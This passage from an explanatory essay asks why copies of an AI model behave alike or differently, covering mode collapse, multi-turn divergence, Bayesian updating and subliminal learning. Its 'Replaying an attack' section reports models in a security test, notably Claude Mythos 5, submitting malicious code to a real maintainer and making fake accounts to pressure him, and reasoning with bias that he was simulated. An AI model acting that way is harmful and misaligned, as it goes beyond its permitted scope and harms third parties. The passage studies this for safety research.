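where u is how good the answer really is, π₀ is the base model's probability for it and α is the strength of the bias. Training maximizes the average reward minus a penalty, with weight β, for moving away from the base model. The best solution makes π(y | x) proportional to π₀(y | x) exp(r/β). Substituting the reward gives

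π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x)^γ exp(u(x, y)/β), with γ = 1 + α/β

Any positive α makes γ greater than 1. Among equally good answers, this has the same effect as lowering the temperature to 1/γ, except that it applies to whole answers instead of single tokens. Suppose the base model gives two equally good jokes probabilities of 60% and 40%. If α is four times β, then γ is 5 and the first joke's share rises to 88%. Two copies that sample independently would then tell the same joke 79% of the time, up from 52%.

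To test for the bias, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a collection of answers that people had rated for correctness and overall helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt that had equal correctness ratings. Raters tended to give higher helpfulness ratings to the answer to which a base model assigned a higher probability. The estimate of α was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another, each with a margin of 0.07. This is good evidence that raters favour typical text, but weaker evidence of a bias, because the more typical answers may also have been better in ways other than correctness, such as clarity.

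Preferences are only part of the cause, because supervised fine-tuning can also reduce diversity. Zhang and colleagues measured the diversity of poems from Tulu 3, an open family of models with published versions from each stage of training. Their score was 1 minus the average cosine similarity, as a percentage. It fell from 45.4% in the base model to 20.8% after supervised fine-tuning, and to 10.8% after training on preferences, so the larger fall came before the model had learned from any preferences. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) likewise cites work that found supervised fine-tuning to be a major source of the loss. The effect depends on how developers fine-tune the model, however. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) uses fine-tuning to correct both this narrowing and the opposite fault, answers that vary too much.

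### Asking for several answers at once

Post-training does not erase the less common answers. Zhang and colleagues proposed a prompt, called verbalized sampling, that brings some of them back. For example, the user asks for five jokes about coffee, with a probability for each, instead of one joke. They argue that a model asked for one joke gives the most typical one, but when it is asked for a distribution, the most typical response is a varied set.

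In creative writing tasks, verbalized sampling raised diversity by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1 compared with asking for one answer at a time. After preference training, Tulu 3 kept about two thirds of the base model's diversity with verbalized sampling, but less than a quarter with ordinary prompts. Human raters scored pairs of jokes from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar), and the average was 1.83 with ordinary prompts and 3.01 with verbalized sampling.

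Most of that gain may come from asking for a list. Jokes requested five at a time, without probabilities, scored 2.93. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found the same pattern on simple questions with many correct answers. When GPT-4o could give up to 50 answers, it covered about 90% of the possibilities with a plain request for many answers and 84% with verbalized sampling. For Llama 8B, the two methods were about equal. Asking for probabilities helped more in the poem and story tests, where plain lists scored little better than requests for a single poem or story.

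Other changes of wording also help. When Schaeffer and colleagues told models to write as a poet known for startling images, the share of classifiable answers that used the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35%, though the number of distinct ideas did not rise significantly. A prompt like this widens the distribution that all the copies draw from, without giving them different starting states.

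### How early differences grow

These experiments mostly involve one request and one answer. In a longer conversation, each copy builds on its own earlier replies, so a small difference can affect everything that follows.

Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, took 600 instructions for tasks such as programming, arithmetic and summarizing documents, and split each into pieces. In one example, a user first asks when Jay will be ready for a snowball fight. In later messages, the user adds how many snowballs Jay wants, how fast he makes them and how fast they melt. Another language model played the user and revealed at most one piece per turn. Laban and colleagues tested 15 models and ran each version of each instruction ten times at temperature 1, producing more than 200,000 conversations.

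The average score fell from about 90% when the models received the whole instruction at once to about 65% when they received it in pieces. Laban and colleagues measured how much the runs differed by taking the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles of the ten scores for each instruction. This gap more than doubled, to about 50 percentage points, while the score at the 90th percentile fell by only 16%. The same model could often do a task in one conversation and fail at it in another.

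Models tended to guess at missing details, offer a full answer too early and then rely on it even after new information had shown it to be wrong. Copies that guess differently continue from different premises. Lowering the temperature did little to prevent this when the instruction came in pieces. The gap was still about 30 points with both GPT-4o and the simulated user at temperature 0, whereas with a complete instruction, moving GPT-4o from temperature 1 to 0 cut the gap from 17.8 points to 2.8. Laban and colleagues suggest that a one-token difference in an early turn can lead to a series of further differences.

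These copies did not receive exactly the same inputs, though. The simulated user chose and worded each message in response to what the model had just written, as real users do, so the gap measures how far whole conversations diverged. The experiment therefore cannot separate the effect of a copy's own words from the effect of the replies they provoked.

Early differences also matter only if later work depends on them. In translation, a mistake in one sentence need not affect the next. The two models tested on a translation task scored about as well when they received a document two sentences per turn as when they received it all at once.

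Newer models still have the problem. According to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, Laban's team repeated the tests on models from GPT-5 onwards and found that the average loss had shrunk from 39% to 33%. In Python programming, some models lost only 10% to 20%. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) tested systems that look up documents before they answer. These also became less accurate and less reliable over several turns, although at least one model kept nearly all of its single-turn performance. Apart from the reliability finding, these results are average losses, which do not measure how far apart the runs were.

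The failures seem to come more from how models handle incomplete requests than from a lack of ability. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) attributes them to models misreading what the user wants. In *Found in Conversation*, Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) trained five small models to wait or ask for missing details, then answer as if they had received everything at once. On arithmetic problems, this training closed 75% to 100% of the gap in average performance.

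A shared message can also restore some of the performance that copies lose after going wrong. On four of the tasks, GPT-4o scored 59% when it received the instruction in pieces. It scored 77% when the user repeated all the pieces in a final message, and 91% when it received the same list in a new conversation, without its earlier guesses in the context.

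## How far do different contexts separate copies?

Copies of one model rarely all start from the same text. One may have a bank's system prompt (the operator's standing instructions) and another a school's, and each may load notes about a different user. If two such copies then read the same document, their contexts stay different as long as the software keeps the earlier text. Their behaviour may still converge if the document affects their answers much more than the earlier text does.

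### The merging of opinions

David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962 that when people start with different beliefs and then see the same evidence, their predictions converge if "they agree on what events are possible", as Miller and Sanchirico (1996) put it in *The Role of Absolute Continuity in "Merging of Opinions" and "Rational Learning"*.

Suppose Ann and Ben are both estimating the probability p that a coin lands heads. Each describes their uncertainty with a beta distribution, Beta(a, b), which has a mean of a/(a + b). Every head adds 1 to a, and every tail adds 1 to b. Ann starts with Beta(1, 9) and Ben with Beta(9, 1), so Ann's first estimate is 0.1 and Ben's is 0.9. After the same 100 flips, 50 of them heads, their estimates are

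Ann: (1 + 50)/(10 + 100) ≈ 0.46

Ben: (9 + 50)/(10 + 100) ≈ 0.54

After n flips the gap is 8/(n + 10), whatever the flips were. It shrinks towards zero without reaching it, so Ann's and Ben's behaviour converges. Their states do not converge, because Ben's a is always 8 higher than Ann's.

How nearly they agree also depends on the question. The table assumes that half the flips are heads.

| Flips seen | Gap on the next flip | Largest gap on any future event |
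|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | almost 1 |
| 100 | 0.07 | 0.56 |
| 1,000 | 0.008 | 0.20 |
| 10,000 | 0.0008 | 0.06 |

Ann and Ben disagree most about whether heads will outnumber tails in the long run. After 100 flips, Ann puts the probability that they will at 22% and Ben puts it at 78%, although they nearly agree about the next flip.

Blackwell and Dubins proved their theorem for the stricter measure. Let P and Q be the probabilities that two people give to whole sequences of observations. After both have seen x₁…xₙ, the largest gap between them is

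dₙ = max over events A of |P(A | x₁…xₙ) − Q(A | x₁…xₙ)|

If every event with probability zero under P also has probability zero under Q, then dₙ approaches 0 with probability 1 under Q. If the converse also holds, both people can be sure of converging.

QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions*, a lecture from an online economics course, proves this with the ratio

Zₙ = Q(x₁…xₙ) / P(x₁…xₙ)

which compares the probabilities that the two people gave to the data in advance. According to P, the expected value of this ratio after the next observation always equals its present value. A ratio that behaves like this and never falls below zero must settle towards some limit, Z. The condition on possible events ensures that, according to Q, the limit is above zero. Q's probabilities for the future are then the same as P's, except that each possible future gets a weight of Z/Zₙ. Once Zₙ has almost settled,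 these weights are close to 1 and the two people agree.

Agreement can take a long time. QuantEcon simulated 80 sequences of flips for people who start with Beta(1, 8) and Beta(8, 1), drawing each coin's bias from Beta(1, 8). After 2,000 flips, the largest gap between them still averaged 0.30. The gap closed most slowly for coins that almost never landed heads, because the person who started with Beta(8, 1) had thought such coins extremely unlikely.

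### Shared evidence without agreement

If Ann is certain that p is 0.30 and Ben is certain that it is 0.75, neither will update, and their predictions will differ by 0.45 on every flip. Ruling out only some values can also prevent agreement. Suppose Ann rules out coins that favour heads, Ben allows any coin, and the coin lands heads 70% of the time. Ben's estimate will approach 0.70, while Ann's will approach 0.50, the closest value she allows.

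*Compatible Measures and Merging* describes many cases in which predictions about the near future converge even though the condition of Blackwell and Dubins fails. For example, Ben's beta distribution spreads probability over a continuous range, so Ben gives probability zero to a long-run frequency of exactly 0.65. Someone who knows that p is exactly 0.65 will never agree with Ben about that event, but Ben's estimate for the next flip will still approach 0.65.

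People may also read the same evidence differently. Suppose Ann and Ben cannot see the coin and rely on someone who reports each flip. Ann trusts the reports, while Ben believes that the reporter always says the opposite of the true result. If 70% of the reports are "heads", Ann will conclude that p is 0.7 and Ben that it is 0.3, and each new report will make both of them more confident. They will still agree that the next report has a 70% chance of being "heads". The theorem holds because it is about what they will observe, but it does not make them agree about the coin.

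Two copies of a model could be in the same position if one's context describes a website as real and the other's describes it as part of an exercise. Both could predict the next page equally well but draw opposite conclusions from it.

System prompts raise a further difficulty because they often contain instructions rather than beliefs. Evidence can correct a wrong estimate, but a copy whose operator asked it to answer in French has no reason to stop after reading a document about coins.

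### Do models update like Ann and Ben?

A model can adapt to examples in its context without any change to its weights. This is called in-context learning, and researchers disagree about how closely it follows Bayes' rule, which Ann and Ben use to update their estimates.

Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025), in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, gave small open models a list of coin flips and measured the probability they assigned to heads on the next one. With no flips listed, every model favoured heads. Telling the base models how often the coin landed heads made little difference, and they generally gave heads a probability of 60% to 80% whatever the stated figure. Versions trained to follow instructions did somewhat better. Seeing actual flips moved the models' predictions much more, roughly as Bayes' rule requires. So two copies of a base model may diverge more after seeing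 different flips than after being given opposite descriptions of the coin.

But the models gave old flips too little weight. Gupta and colleagues found that the models' predictions fitted a version of Bayes' rule that multiplies a and b by a number γ before adding each flip. The standard rule has γ = 1. The best-fitting γ was 0.88 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.47 for its instruction-tuned version. If Ann and Ben updated with γ = 0.88, the gap between their estimates after 50 flips would be about 0.002 instead of 0.13. They would agree sooner because both had forgotten their starting estimates, but their shared estimate would depend mostly on the last few flips.

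In *BayesBench*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) showed 100 coin flips, one per turn, to seven open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. The smaller models tended to stay too close to 50%, while the larger ones often moved too far towards 0% or 100%.

*Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (2024) argues that it is not. Suppose a model gives heads a probability of 60%, samples a flip from its own prediction and adds it to the list of flips. If it follows Bayes' rule, its next prediction may be higher or lower, but it must still be 60% on average. The models passed this test for short sequences but drifted in longer ones. Their predictions also depended on the order of the flips, which a Bayesian who thinks that all the flips come from one coin would ignore.

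Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept these findings but argue that the resulting errors can be small. After 256 flips, Qwen2.5-7B needed an average of only 0.020 bits more than an exact Bayesian to encode the next flip, which takes one bit if the coin is fair. The 14B version needed 0.011 bits more. A theorem in the paper implies that if two copies of the 7B model read the same 256 flips in different random orders, their probabilities for heads differ by at most about 17 percentage points (as a root mean square). This limit is loose, so the typical difference may be much smaller.

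Much of this evidence comes from models that answer without reasoning first. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) reports that recent reasoning models can calculate the exact Bayesian answer when the problem states a starting distribution, and that they stay consistent over more than ten observations. When they can also run code, they come close to the Bayesian answer even on problems with no exact formula. *Position* (2026), which argues for building Bayesian updating into systems of AI agents, suggests that earlier results conflict because behaviour depends on the training data and the design of the prompt.

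The theorem is therefore a fair guide to copies that work out probabilities explicitly, but a weaker one to copies in ordinary conversations, where nobody states a starting distribution and the copy has to decide what counts as evidence.

### Context compared with chance

Random sampling makes copies differ even when they share a context, so the effect of a different context is whatever it adds to this. Suppose copies do something with probability r in one context and s in another. Two copies with different contexts then disagree with probability r(1 − s) + s(1 − r). Subtracting the average rate of disagreement between copies that share a context leaves

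(r − s)²

The different contexts add only one percentage point of disagreement if the rates are 50% and 60%, but they account for all of it if the rates are 0% and 100%.

By this measure, a persona can have a modest effect. Schaeffer and colleagues tested a poet persona that cut the most common idea's share of answers by about 13 percentage points. If the drop were the same for a single prompt, the persona would add less than two points of disagreement about whether to use that idea. The persona could still change the wording a lot.

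How users present themselves can also have little effect on a model's conclusion. Samanta and colleagues took posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and readers judge who was in the wrong. They presented the same facts neutrally, in a way that conceded fault, and in a way that defended the writer. The style may not have changed the verdict significantly, but it changed the rest of the reply. Users who conceded fault got more reassurance, and users who defended themselves got more sympathy relative to the other person. Taking part in the conversation affected the models' judgement more than style did, making them favour the user more than when they only read the same evidence.

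Even the order of questions can change a model's answers. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) compared people with two models on judgements about whether men and women were pilots. Asking first how likely the evidence was under each possibility changed the probabilities the models gave, but not those people gave.

### Replaying an attack

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave several models a cybersecurity challenge. They had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, and they also had access to the real internet. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs. In ten of them, a model took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts nine such runs out of 43 for its own model, Claude Mythos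 5. If two of those 43 runs were picked at random, there would be a 34% chance that only one included such action, even though both used the same model and the same challenge.

In the worst run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. AISI (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted. Mythos 5 had described the maintainer as a "persona" in the exercise, which suggests it might have stopped if it had known the maintainer was a real person.

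Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, tested this for AISI by replaying the run from just before Mythos 5 submitted the code. They had the evaluation's usual software summarize the run so far and replaced misleading words such as "persona" with neutral ones. They then added up to 16 facts, which stated or implied that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test and that the internet was real. A copy continued from this edited summary for up to 50 turns, while a simulator with no internet access generated the results of its actions. They did 25 runs with no added facts, 25 with two, and so on up to 16.

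The added facts did not lower Mythos 5's attack rate. With all 16 in the summary, it continued the attack in all 25 runs. That result is compatible with a true rate as low as about 89%. When the team also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it continued in three runs out of 25. By the measure above, the 16 facts added no detectable disagreement between copies, while the prohibition added about 77 percentage points.

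Copies with the same edited summary also responded differently when the team asked them about the attack instead of letting them continue. With about four added facts, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person, a judgement it did not show when it continued the task with the same facts. Five of the six other models in the main comparison also often attacked in situations where they said that this would harm real people. The result depends partly on the question, though. When the team asked only whether the maintainer was real, only Mythos 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Opus 5 showed a clear gap between what they said and what they did.

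Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that Mythos 5's training to behave well may carry over less to long, difficult tasks than to direct questions. They could not test this because they lacked details of the training.

Part of the explanation may be that Mythos 5 misread the evidence. When the team asked whether the maintainer was real, Mythos 5 often concluded that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file named CLAUDE.md, which holds instructions for an AI coding assistant. But many human programmers use such assistants. Under Bayes' rule, a clue that is equally likely whether the maintainer is real or simulated should leave the odds unchanged. Mythos 5 sometimes treated the date, 2026, as a sign of a simulation, although it was released that year. The team identified 15 types of invalid argument in the models' answers, and all of them favored the conclusion that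 the maintainer was simulated. Like Ben with the reversed reports, a copy that reasons this way can see more and more evidence without coming to agree with a copy that reads it correctly. As the task went on, Mythos 5 did say more often that the maintainer was simulated.

A replay of this kind cannot repeat the original act, so it measures how often copies in a similar position do something similar. Each copy samples its own tokens, the simulator responds differently to different actions, and the summary leaves out much of the original context. The rate also depends heavily on where the copies start:

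| What Mythos 5 started from | Runs | What the researchers counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original challenge | 43 | Any unsanctioned action | 21% |
| 100 simulated challenges, after failed attempts | 500 | Trying to deliver malicious code to an outsider | 60% |
| The replay, with 16 added facts | 25 | Continuing the attack | 100% |
| The replay, with 16 added facts and "DO NOT ATTACK" | 25 | Continuing the attack | 12% |

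The rows are counts of different actions, so the comparison is rough. But most runs of the original challenge never led to unsanctioned action, while every copy that started from the edited summary without the prohibition continued the attack. The choices that separated the runs therefore seem to have come before the point where the replay began.

The rate also depended heavily on the model in the 100 simulated challenges. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra tried to deliver malicious code in 32% of its runs, Opus 5 in 1% and Claude Opus 5.5 in none. GPT-6 Astra usually stated that the results of its actions were fabricated, so it might act differently on the real internet. Opus 5.5 did not attack in the replay either, but it more often reasoned that it might be in a test of its alignment. That suspicion may partly explain its good record, and a copy in ordinary use might not suspect a test.

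## Does shared training make separate models alike?

A running copy's weights stay fixed, so they belong to Ashby's table, but training changes them. Training is therefore a separate machine with input, in which the weights are the state, each batch of training examples is an input, and the training algorithm is the table. *A Dynamical Systems Perspective on the Analysis of Neural Networks* (2025) treats training this way, with each possible batch defining a map from old weights to new ones. Many algorithms also keep running averages of past updates, which are part of the state. If two runs start with different weights and receive the same batches in the same order, Ashby's law suggests that their weights may stop depending on where they started.

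### A loss with one lowest point

Training lowers a loss, a number that measures how badly a model does on a batch. At each step, gradient descent calculates the slope of the loss for every weight and moves that weight downhill by the slope times the learning rate. The simplest case has one weight w and the loss

½c(w − b)²

where b is the value that would suit the batch best and c is the curvature. The slope is c(w − b), so a step with learning rate r gives

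new w = w − rc(w − b)

This is the rule of the simple recurrent model again, with 1 − rc in place of a. If two runs receive the same batch, the gap between their weights therefore becomes 1 − rc times what it was. With c = 2 and r = 0.1, the factor is 0.8:

| Batch | Best value b | Run 1 | Run 2 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 3 | 0.60 | 8.60 | 8.00 |
| 2 | 5 | 1.48 | 7.88 | 6.40 |
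| 3 | 4 | 1.98 | 7.10 | 5.12 |

After 50 batches the gap is about 0.00014, whatever the batches contained. The gap shrinks if rc is between 0 and 2, disappears in one step if rc is 1, and grows if rc is above 2. The order of the batches matters, as it did for Ashby's machines. If the first two batches had been swapped, Run 1 would have reached 1.40 instead of 1.48.

A model with many weights has a different curvature in each direction. In a direction with c = 0.01, the same learning rate multiplies the gap by 0.999 at each step, so 37% of the gap is left after 1,000 steps. A higher learning rate would close that gap faster, but could make the gap grow in the directions with the highest curvature.

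*How iteration order influences convergence and stability in deep learning* (2025) extends the result to any strongly convex loss, meaning one that curves upwards by at least some minimum amount everywhere. If the curvature is always between c and C, a step multiplies the squared distance between two runs by at most

1 − 2rc + r²C²

which is below 1 if the learning rate is small enough. *Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2026) proves a similar result for runs that share randomly chosen batches. The weights themselves need not settle, because each new batch pulls them towards a different value. *Generalization at the Edge of Stability* (2026) describes where they end up by fixing the sequence of batches and moving the start further and further into the past, as Propp and Wilson did with their Markov chains.

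### Why deep networks keep their differences

A deep network can reach its lowest loss at many different settings of its weights. Suppose a tiny network multiplies its input by a weight a and then by a weight b, and the right output equals the input. The weights a = b = 1 give the right output, but so do a = b = −1, and a = 2 with b = ½. Training does not push runs that reach different solutions closer together, because each already has the lowest possible loss.

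Training preserves some of the initial difference between runs. If g is the slope of the loss with respect to the product ab, one step of gradient descent with learning rate r multiplies a² − b² by 1 − r²g². This factor is very close to 1 when steps are small, and it approaches 1 as the network learns and g falls to zero. Two runs that start with a² − b² at 3.75 and 0 will therefore keep different weights, even if they receive the same batches and learn the same function.

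Larger networks have far more equivalent arrangements. Swapping two neurons in a layer, along with their connections, leaves the output unchanged, so a layer of 256 neurons has 256! equivalent orderings, a number with 507 digits. Researchers therefore often ask whether two networks lie in the same valley of the loss, not whether their weights match. They average the two sets of weights in varying proportions and check whether the loss stays low along the line between them. If it does, the networks have linear mode connectivity. In the tiny network, the solutions (1, 1) and (−1, −1) fail this test because their midpoint is (0, 0), which always outputs zero.

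In *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019) used the test to find out when the outcome of training becomes fixed. They partly trained an image classifier, copied it, and finished training each copy on the data in a different random order. When they split the copies at the very start, all but the smallest type of network ended in different valleys, and the network halfway between the two copies did no better than guessing. When they split the copies after 3% of training for one network, or 20% for a larger one, the copies ended in the same valley regardless of data order.

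That experiment gave copies in the same state different inputs. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, did the reverse, which is closer to Ashby's case. They copied an image classifier, slightly changed the weights of one copy, and gave both the same batches in the same order. At the start of training, changing a single weight was enough to send the copies to different valleys. The same change had much less effect after only 0.5% of training.

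This is consistent with Ashby's theorem, which implies that the number of distinct states among copies given the same inputs can never increase. Two copies in different states can still move further apart.

The copies may have learned different functions as well as different weights. Kwok and colleagues reordered the neurons of one copy to match the other as closely as they could, but the barrier between the two remained. Small changes mattered much less in a model that had already been trained on another task, though more of this earlier training sometimes made language models less stable.

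Later work found more connections between separately trained networks. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) accounts for symmetries other than the order of neurons and reports low-loss lines between independently trained GPT-2 models. *Beyond Structural Symmetries* (2026) reports that very wide networks often pass the test without any realignment. One explanation is that the two networks' weights barely interfere when averaged, so the averaged network acts like the two working side by side. In that case, passing the test would not show that they had learned the same thing.

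### Different weights, similar predictions

Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared predictions instead of weights. They used small open language models called Pythia, with 14 million to 410 million parameters, in versions that differ in their starting weights and in the order of their training text. For each context, they measured the distance between two versions' next-token probabilities p and q with the Kullback–Leibler divergence

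Σᵢ pᵢ log(pᵢ/qᵢ)

which is zero only if the two distributions are identical.

| Training step | What the models learn | Distance between versions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 16 | Very little; all tokens are about equally likely | Hardly changes |
| 16 to 256 | How common each token is | Falls sharply |
| 256 to 2,000 | How to use the context | Rises sharply |
| After 2,000 | How to use longer contexts | Falls slowly in the larger models |

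Each version's predictions kept getting closer to the patterns in real text throughout training, but in a different way, even while the versions were becoming less alike. Versions of the larger models became more alike again in the last phase, while versions of the smallest ended about as different from each other as they began.

After training on the same text, the versions agreed closely on common tokens and on words such as "the" and "of", but they differed more on rare tokens than they had before training. Traces of a run's starting point may also last, since *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) cites work showing that language models can retain a fingerprint of their training seed.

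### A preference hidden in numbers

In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that a language model can pass a trait to another model through data unrelated to the trait. They called this subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the basic experiment. A teacher model receives a system prompt that begins "You love cats. You think about cats all the time." The teacher then continues lists of random three-digit numbers, and software discards any answer that contains anything except numbers and separators. A second model, the student, trains on the remaining answers without seeing the prompt. When asked for its favourite animal, the student is then more likely to choose cats.

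*Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) adds that the original filter removed 23% to 38% of the answers and that each student trained on 10,000 of the remaining answers. Cloud's team got reliable results with OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, but with the open model Qwen2.5-7B they got them only for some animals. Teachers could also pass on traits through code and written reasoning, and they could transmit misaligned behaviour as well as a liking for an animal. A teacher could get the trait from fine-tuning instead of a prompt.

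The effect appeared mostly when the teacher and student had the same base model or closely matched ones. A message about cats in the numbers would not easily explain this, because any capable model might pick it up. Shuffling the numbers across the answers also greatly weakened the effect in GPT-4.1 nano, which suggests their arrangement mattered.

### Why a common start matters

Cloud's team also proved a theorem about a single small step of training. Suppose the teacher and student start with the same weights, and the teacher then takes a small step Δ that lowers its loss on some trait. For an unrelated input, let J be the table showing how much each output changes when each weight changes. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about JΔ. If the student takes a gradient step to reduce the squared difference, its weights change by

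rJᵀJΔ

where Jᵀ is J with its rows and columns swapped. Multiplying this change by the teacher's step gives

Δ · (rJᵀJΔ) = r|JΔ|² ≥ 0

So the student never moves away from the teacher's direction, whatever the unrelated input is. Because the teacher's step was in the direction that lowers the trait loss fastest, the student's step cannot raise that loss, to a first approximation.

Suppose a model's liking for owls depends on a weight u, and its answer to a number question depends on u + v. If the teacher's u rises by 0.1, so does its answer. Training a student with the same starting weights to match that answer can raise u and v by 0.05 each, which gives the student half the teacher's increase in liking for owls. If another model's answer depended on v − u, training it to give the same higher answer would raise v and lower u, so it would like owls less.

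The theorem covers only one training step, but real training takes many, and the student's weights soon move away from their starting values. In *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, Kitkana and Arora (2026) tested whether the effect lasts over many steps in a small classifier of handwritten digits. The classifier had ten outputs for the digits and three extra outputs with no assigned meaning. The teacher learned to recognize digits. The student started with the same weights as the teacher and trained only to match the teacher's three extra outputs on images of random noise. It still recognized 55% of real digits on average, compared with 10% for guessing.

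The gradient for matching the teacher was nearly at right angles to the gradient for recognizing digits, but the two pointed slightly the same way on 78% of steps. When Kitkana and Arora removed the shared part from each step, digit-recognition accuracy fell to 10%, although the student matched the three outputs as well as before.

Under Ashby's law, shared inputs erase information about a machine's starting state. Subliminal learning adds that the starting state determines what an input does. A list of numbers can move a model towards its teacher's preference for owls if the two share a starting state, but have no such effect on a model that started differently. This can happen without anyone intending it.

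### How much has to be the same?

Later studies support this account but show that a common start isn't always necessary. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, found that the teacher's prompt works much like adding a fixed vector to the numbers inside the model, and that the student learns a similar vector. Different models represent the same concept in different directions, so a vector for "owl" in one may not work in another. Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, added the same random noise to the weights of the teacher and student before the experiment. This made the transfer 1.9 times as strong in Google's Gemma and 1.3 times as strong in Llama. The result suggests that the signal depends on accidental quirks that the two models share, since noise should have weakened a signal that depended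 on real associations between numbers and animals.

In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) varied what the teacher and student had in common, using small Pythia and OLMo models, whose training data are public. For each pair, they counted the students that favoured the target animal more than every control student did, and measured how much more probability those students assigned to that animal than their own controls did.

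| What the teacher and student shared | Students above every control | Median gain among them (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia: the same trained model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia: starting weights, but not data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia: data order, but not starting weights | 16% | 1.9 |
| Pythia: neither | 19% | 0.8 |
| OLMo: the same trained model | 86% | 9.6 |
| OLMo: starting weights, but not training text | 37% | 2.1 |
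| OLMo: training text, but not starting weights | 48% | 3.4 |
| OLMo: neither | 37% | 2.5 |

Preferences passed between models that shared neither their initial weights nor their training text, and between Pythia and OLMo. But sharing an already trained model mattered far more than sharing only its initial random weights. In Pythia, some of the strongest transfers between different models came after long training that also made the student model worse at predicting text.

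Part of the signal may simply be how often the teacher used each number. Tang and colleagues made artificial lists that matched the teacher's only in these frequencies. The lists kept 40% to 92% of the effect in Pythia, but only 5% to 36% in OLMo. An unrelated model could also learn a difference in frequency, although the experiment did not test whether this explains transfer between models.

Nief and colleagues, who are more sceptical, found that the effect disappeared when they trained all of a student's weights instead of using LoRA, which trains a small addition to the weights. Tang and colleagues did get transfer while training all the weights of a small Pythia model, so LoRA is not essential. The effect is still fragile. When Nief and colleagues trained a Qwen student on numbers from a teacher that favoured wolves, about half its answers named wolves under the system prompt used in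 training, but only 13% did under an empty one. The rate before training was 9%.

A student may also acquire a related trait instead of the teacher's own. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, found that a teacher that favoured emerald could raise a student's probability of "green" more than that of "emerald". In 75% of their 900 tests, some other trait gained more than the teacher's.

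Vo and colleagues tracked a preference for owls through ten generations in three lineages, training a fresh copy of Qwen2.5-7B for each generation on numbers produced by the previous one. Owls appeared in 56% of the first students' answers and 21% of the tenth generation's. Without the usual system prompt, the tenth generation never mentioned owls, although measurements inside the network still showed a shift towards them. Two models, like Ashby's calculators, can therefore give the same answers to some inputs and still differ in ways that only other inputs reveal.

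### Models from different companies

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested whether separate models make the same mistakes. The study used two public collections of answers to multiple-choice questions, one from Hugging Face with 349 models and 12,032 questions, and one from Stanford's Helm project with 71 models and 14,042 questions. It measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong.

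On Helm, when two models both answered a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choice among the three wrong options. On Hugging Face, where most questions had ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%. Every pair of models on Hugging Face and 97.5% of pairs on Helm agreed more often than chance.

Kim and colleagues then used a regression to see which features of a pair of models were associated with more agreement. On Hugging Face, a shared developer added 6.6 percentage points and a shared architecture added 7.6. When both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average, agreement was about 5 points higher on Hugging Face and 13.5 points higher on Helm, where a shared developer added only 2.2. Choosing models from different companies may therefore reduce shared errors less than one might expect, especially among the most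 accurate models.

Some pairs agreed even more than these features would predict. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 were both wrong on about 22% of the Helm questions, and they chose the same wrong answer on 99.87% of those. Kim and colleagues knew of no published connection between the two.

### How much agreement comes from being right?

Two good models agree on most questions because both are right, which does not show that they share any weakness. Suppose each is right on 80% of four-option questions:

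| How the two models make mistakes | Both right | Same wrong answer | Total agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independently, choosing at random among wrong answers | 64% | 1.3% | 65% |
| Independently, but with the same wrong answer 60% of the time when both fail | 64% | 2.4% | 66% |
| On exactly the same questions, with the same wrong answer 60% of the time | 80% | 12% | 92% |

Kim and colleagues' main measure compares two models' answers only on questions that both got wrong. It can therefore distinguish the first row from the second, but not the second from the third. Error correlation also depends on how often the models fail together.

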